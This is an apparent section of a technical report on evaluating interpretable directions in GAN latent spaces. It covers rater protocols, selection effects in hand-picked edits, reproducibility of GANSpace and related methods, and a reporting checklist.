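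These studies differ on how well AI models can replace human raters. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.84 between human accuracy and that of Claude Sonnet 3.5. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people scored the other two methods almost equally (1.92 and 1.95), but Gemini scored one clearly higher than the other (2.57 against 1.90). *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between a language model's scores and those of 16 people on vision features. That estimate is based on only 14 images from two features, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

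Chiaburu and colleagues also found that most participants correctly described the two features as "branches" and "water", but had more trouble predicting how strongly each feature would respond to new images. Finding a plausible name for a feature is easier than using that name to make predictions, so a good test should require raters to predict.

### A protocol for rating an axis

The following procedure combines the strongest parts of these designs. It applies to a set of candidate directions in one generator, with the step range already fixed.

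1. Recruit raters who had no part in the search and don't work on image generators. Pay them, and start with a few practice examples made with ordinary image software.
2. Mix the candidates with random directions and single coordinates in a random order, using the same codes for all of them and no method labels. For the original BigGAN, add random directions confined to one chunk. Include some pairs of identical images to catch raters who report changes that aren't there.
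3. Test consistency before showing any names. Present five before-and-after pairs, four made with the same direction and one with a different direction, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing gives 20%. A direction that always mixes the same two changes can pass, so this step isn't enough by itself.
4. Ask other raters to describe the change in their own words, including anything else that changed. Compare descriptions of the same direction with descriptions of unrelated directions, to see how much agreement is due to vague wording.
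5. Test the name with new raters and new codes. Show four edited images and ask which one matches the name. At least one of the wrong images should show the most likely confusion, such as an older face without eyeglasses when the name is "eyeglasses". Add a "none of these" option.
6. Repeat the name test separately for every class on which the axis is supposed to work.
7. Publish each rater's answer for every direction, and calculate margins of error that allow for raters agreeing with one another.

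For the name test, 30 codes with one answer each would be better than three codes with five answers each, because they cover more of the latent space. Raters who only guess will get 13 or more of the 30 right about 2% of the time, while raters who recognise the change in 60% of images will do so about 98% of the time. A researcher who tests a hundred names should still expect about two to pass by luck and should retest the ones that pass.

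When comparing two methods, the number of directions matters more than the number of raters. If the correlation between raters is 0.5, 120 directions are worth at most 240 independent marks, however many people rate them. Three raters per direction already give the equivalent of 180, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 in MOS. Detecting a difference of 0.03, like the one in BigGAN, would take about 3,800 independent marks per method, which means repeating the search many times. For most purposes, it makes more sense to report such a result as a tie.

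Raters could also test an axis meant for an editing tool by using it to reproduce a target image. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people controls for a model's latent numbers and asked them to turn one image into another. On simple datasets with known factors, people's performance on this task distinguished models with disentangled controls from models with entangled ones much more reliably than a task in which people guessed the value of one hidden number. For a GAN, one could give raters a few named sliders and a target image made by moving some of them. People can sometimes reach a target by trial and error, so the time they take and the number of wrong moves they make are as important as whether they succeed.

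AI raters could make the early steps cheaper, especially when there are hundreds of candidate axes. They should first rate a sample that includes random directions and that people have also rated. People should still carry out the name test.

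## Avoiding selection effects when axes are picked by eye

After a search without labels, a person still has to decide which directions to keep. In the GANSpace interface by Härkönen and colleagues, the user tries sliders and layer ranges, then names and saves any change that looks clean. The published figures show only some of these edits on a few images, so readers don't see the directions and images that were left out.

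### Counting the candidate edits

A StyleGAN2 that makes 1024×1024 images has 18 layers. An edit can start at any layer and end at that layer or any later one, which gives 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171 ranges. With 512 principal components, the number of candidate edits is

512 × 171 = 87,552

before anyone chooses a step size. One reviewer of the paper by Härkönen and colleagues raised this problem, and put the number of directions to inspect in the order of dL², for d components and L layers.

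It is very unlikely that anyone looked at all 87,552 possible edits, since that would take about 122 hours at five seconds each. Many are also nearly the same, because an edit to layers 3–7 will usually look much like an edit to layers 3–8. The published edits were therefore not chosen from 87,552 separate attempts. And if a direction turns the head in every new image, the edit is real no matter how many others the user rejected first.

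The number of candidate directions affects how much a few good examples prove. Suppose a muddled edit has a one-in-five chance of looking clean on each image, independently of the others. If someone judged all the candidates on five images, about 28 muddled edits would look clean on all five. With ten images, the expected number falls below 0.01, so testing on more images removes most of this risk with little extra work. Readers also can't learn from a gallery how common usable edits are. Another reviewer asked how many directions the team had considered before finding one for "glasses", but the published paper doesn't report the number.

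### Examples picked after the fact

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues state that they focus on BigGAN directions that have the same effect in every class, and omit those that change day to night in one class and the background in another. This selection is reasonable for an illustration, but the resulting figures can't support a claim that directions usually carry over between classes.

Hand-picking is riskier when researchers do it for a rival method. *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* (2021) compares its directions for yaw, blond hair and pitch with the closest matches that a manual search found among SeFa's directions. A careless search would have made SeFa look worse than it is. The paper gives the index of each chosen direction, so others can repeat the choice, and it adjusts the steps so that all the methods change the target attribute by a similar amount.

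Researchers can reduce selection effects by fixing the selection rule before they look at any images, for example by using the first 20 codes from a stated random seed and showing the first 20 directions in order. The supplement by Härkönen and colleagues shows components 0 to 19 in order, beside 20 random directions, for three StyleGAN2 generators and for BigGAN-deep's husky images.

Directions taken in order look less impressive than a hand-picked gallery. In *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, raters scored GANSpace's first ten components 3.45 out of 5 for being meaningful, but only 2.46 for changing one thing at a time. These scores come from a study promoting a rival method, but they are probably a better guide to what a new user will find than edits that someone has already tuned layer by layer.

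### Names that fit only a few images

The name given to an axis may fit the images that suggested it but not others. Härkönen and colleagues show that StyleGAN directions they had labelled "baldness" and "white hair" gave different results on different faces.

To check a direction's name, a researcher can find and name the direction on one set of latent codes, write down what it should change, and then count how often that change occurs on a second set. The second set needs to be fairly large, because an edit that works on all of 20 new images could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 successes out of 60, the limit is about 5%.

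### Duplicates counted as separate finds

Several directions can have almost the same effect, so a long list of axes may contain few distinct ones. Härkönen and colleagues could often get similar effects from more than one component. The problem is worse for StyleGAN2's single channels. According to *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, more than 300 of them control hair.

That paper also offers a remedy, which is to group channels by what they do to the image. It moves each channel up and down in 128 codes, maps where the two resulting images differ, and clusters channels whose maps are alike. This gives about 20 to 40 groups, depending on the layer. The method then chooses channels one at a time, and values the ones it has already taken from a group at

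log(1 + sum of their scores)

where a channel's score is the average size of the change it causes. Suppose that two hair channels score 5 and 4, and a mouth channel scores 3. After the first hair channel, the second would add only log 10 − log 6 = 0.51, while the mouth channel would add log 4 = 1.39. The method therefore picks the mouth channel next. Without this term, the 25 highest-ranked channels for faces covered only two regions.

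Anyone who reports how many axes they found could cluster them this way and count the groups. The maps show only where an image changes, so hair colour and hair length may fall in the same group. A person should look at each group before merging its members.

### Results that change with the seed or the sample

Searches that start from random numbers, such as Voynov and Babenko's, can find different directions each time. PCA can also vary, because a new sample of codes may mix two components that have almost equal variance, so component 44 in one run may not match component 44 in the next. SeFa avoids this because it works from fixed weights, but retraining the generator would change SeFa's directions too.

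Researchers can check named axes by repeating the search with several seeds and fresh samples, matching directions across runs by their effects on the same images, and reporting which named axes reappear. They should also vary the search settings, especially the number of directions, and make the same comparison.

### Rerunning GANSpace

Dasu and T.K. (2022), in *[Re] GANSpace*, repeated the StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 experiments of Härkönen and colleagues for a reproducibility challenge. They rewrote the method in TensorFlow instead of the original PyTorch. They report that all of these experiments worked, and provide five scripts that redraw the original figures. They did not reproduce the BigGAN-deep results.

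The evidence is pictures to compare by eye, without ratings from other people. The scripts apply edits that Härkönen and colleagues had already tuned by hand, so the success confirms that those components and layers do what the figures show. It doesn't test whether someone who had never seen the names would come up with a similar list.

Dasu and T.K. also browsed a StyleGAN2 trained on beetles and found an edit that adds a pattern to the shell. The pattern varies with the seed. "Adds a pattern" is a fair name for the edit, but someone who had tried only one seed might have named it after the one pattern they saw.

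In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) ran new GANSpace searches on StyleGAN2 and a much lighter GAN, both trained on FFHQ faces. They found directions for pose, age, skin colour and smile in each. They judged the edits by eye and found many highly entangled. This overlap between the two GANs is better evidence that the named directions aren't peculiar to one generator, although a person who expects a smile direction has a good chance of spotting one among 500 components.

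They also computed FID between 1,000 generated images and edited versions of the same images. For StyleGAN2, the FID was 25.26 with steps of up to 3 and 33.33 with steps of up to 6. A direction that changed nothing would get the best possible score on this test, so the test can't confirm that a direction's name is correct.

The results also depended on the number of components. When Palaev and colleagues replaced PCA with independent component analysis, 100 components gave visibly cleaner edits in StyleGAN2 than 20 did. In the lighter GAN, going from 500 to 1,000 components made little difference.

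### Voynov and Babenko's method on chest scans

Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, tried Voynov and Babenko's method on 246,016 slices from the chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder, each with 32-dimensional latent codes. They tested each generator with two reconstructors and three sets of directions, for twelve set-ups in all. One set had 32 directions that had to be perpendicular, and the other two had 32 and 100 directions without that constraint.

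Schön named the directions by himself, first from eight animations of each direction and then from eight still images. He had no formal training in reading medical images, and the team acknowledges that a more experienced person might have found more interesting directions.

Eight names came up in all twelve set-ups: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size, and position along the body. In each set-up, only some of the eight were clean enough to use. Their recurrence across two very different generators is the strongest result, because a quirk of one network would be unlikely to appear in both. However, the same person labelled every set-up, and after seeing "thickness" in one he could easily have looked for it in the next. Width, height and size also overlap, since making something wider and taller makes it larger, so there may be fewer than eight separate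 findings.

Position along the body is the most surprising of the eight, because the generators were trained only on single slices, never on a whole scan. It is also the easiest to check, because the real scans contain the neighbouring slices. One could measure whether a step along the direction changes a generated slice the way real slices change from one to the next.

Asking for 100 directions reduced entanglement but produced more duplicates. With 100 directions in the GAN, the larger reconstructor identified 95% correctly and the smaller one 93%, but Schön and colleagues found the smaller one's directions easier to interpret.

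### A map of the whole latent space

In *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, Vali and Bäckström lay a single curve through the latent space and look at the images along it. The curve consists of N points, c₁ to c_N, joined by straight lines. In each round of training, the method picks a random place on every line,

(1 − λ)cⱼ + λcⱼ₊₁, with λ between 0 and 1

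matches each sampled code with the nearest of these places, and moves the points to reduce the squared distance. The curve ends up running mostly through regions that contain codes, and neighbouring points give similar images.

With 32 points in StyleGAN2's W space, babies' faces appeared along one stretch of the curve, hats along another and eyeglasses along a third. If two neighbouring images differ mainly in one property, the line between their latent points is a candidate axis for that property, and the user already has a name for it before trying the edit on other images.

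The map makes browsing easier but does not remove selection effects. Vali and Bäckström found their directions by looking at curves with up to 4,096 points, joined by 4,095 lines. Each line can be applied to 171 layer ranges, so the largest curve gives about 700,000 candidate edits, eight times the number for GANSpace.

Vali and Bäckström tested the chosen directions on new codes. Twenty people ranked the edits from several methods on 100 random codes, and preferred the curve's directions for smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race. For rotation and gender, the curve's directions ranked about the same as those from the closest competing method. Vali and Bäckström also used pretrained networks to measure seven properties along each direction, for 1,000 codes. The table gives the share of the total correlation with the step that comes from the property the direction is named for. This share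 would be 1 if no other property were correlated with the step.

| Direction | Curve | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 | – |
| Age | 0.37 | – | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The curve clearly leads only for gender. GANSpace's published "smile" direction hardly correlates with the smile score, and age has the largest share, at 0.53. The low correlation doesn't prove that the name is wrong, because a smile score that rises and then falls along the path could also produce it, but it is a good reason to test a published name before relying on it.

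A "bicolor" direction, which gives an animal a two-coloured face, worked on cats and dogs and more or less on wolves. It failed on foxes, leopards, cheetahs, tigers and lions, even with larger steps. Vali and Bäckström say this is because the training photographs contain no two-coloured faces of those species.

The other test checks whether the result depends on how training starts. On CIFAR10, the curve grouped images by class under all 18 combinations of curve length, batch size and learning rate. But horses took up about a quarter of the curve when training began with 4 points, and a more proportionate share when it began with 8 or 16. A user who saw only the 4-point version might have concluded that horses fill a quarter of the generator's latent space.

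### When browsing is enough

Härkönen and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory. They wanted people to browse what a GAN has learned without deciding in advance what to look for, and they note that it would be hard to know beforehand which edits are possible. The conference accepted their paper on similar grounds. Some reviewers doubted that principal components were the right choice, but the final assessment was that the directions are reasonable and work in practice.

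This is a good defence of an editing tool. The user sees every result and can undo a bad one, so a slider that works on 70% of faces is still useful. Browsing can also show that a generator can make a particular change, since that takes only one clear example.

Picking axes by eye isn't enough if nobody will look at each edited image. Schön and colleagues suggest using their directions to correct imbalances of sex and weight in medical datasets. A program might then produce thousands of scans, and if the "breast size" direction also altered the lungs, every scan could contain the error.

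Claims about what a model has learned also need more evidence. A researcher who claims that BigGAN has one zoom control for all its classes has to test many classes and count the failures. To show that principal components make GANSpace's edits clean, a researcher has to rule out the effect of restricting each edit to certain layers. A reviewer of the GANSpace paper pressed this point both before and after Härkönen and colleagues replied, because they had never applied random directions to the same subsets of layers.

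A blind test could show whether principal components yield more reusable edits than random directions in W. Users would browse a mixture of the two, scaled to have similar-sized effects, without knowing which was which. They would have the same layer controls and the same time for both. Researchers would then count how many saved edits of each kind still work on new images.

### Checklist

Authors can report the following, and readers can look for it:

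- roughly how many directions, layer ranges and step sizes people tried, and how many edits they kept
- a selection rule and random seeds fixed before anyone looked at the images
- the first 10 or 20 directions in order, including failures, next to any hand-picked examples
- a success count for each name on new codes, separately for every class it should cover
- the number of axes left after grouping those with the same effect
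- which axes came back with new seeds, samples and settings
- random directions and rival methods that had the same layer choices and search time
- who named and judged the axes, and whether they knew which method had produced them
- the vectors, layers and step sizes, so that others can repeat the edits
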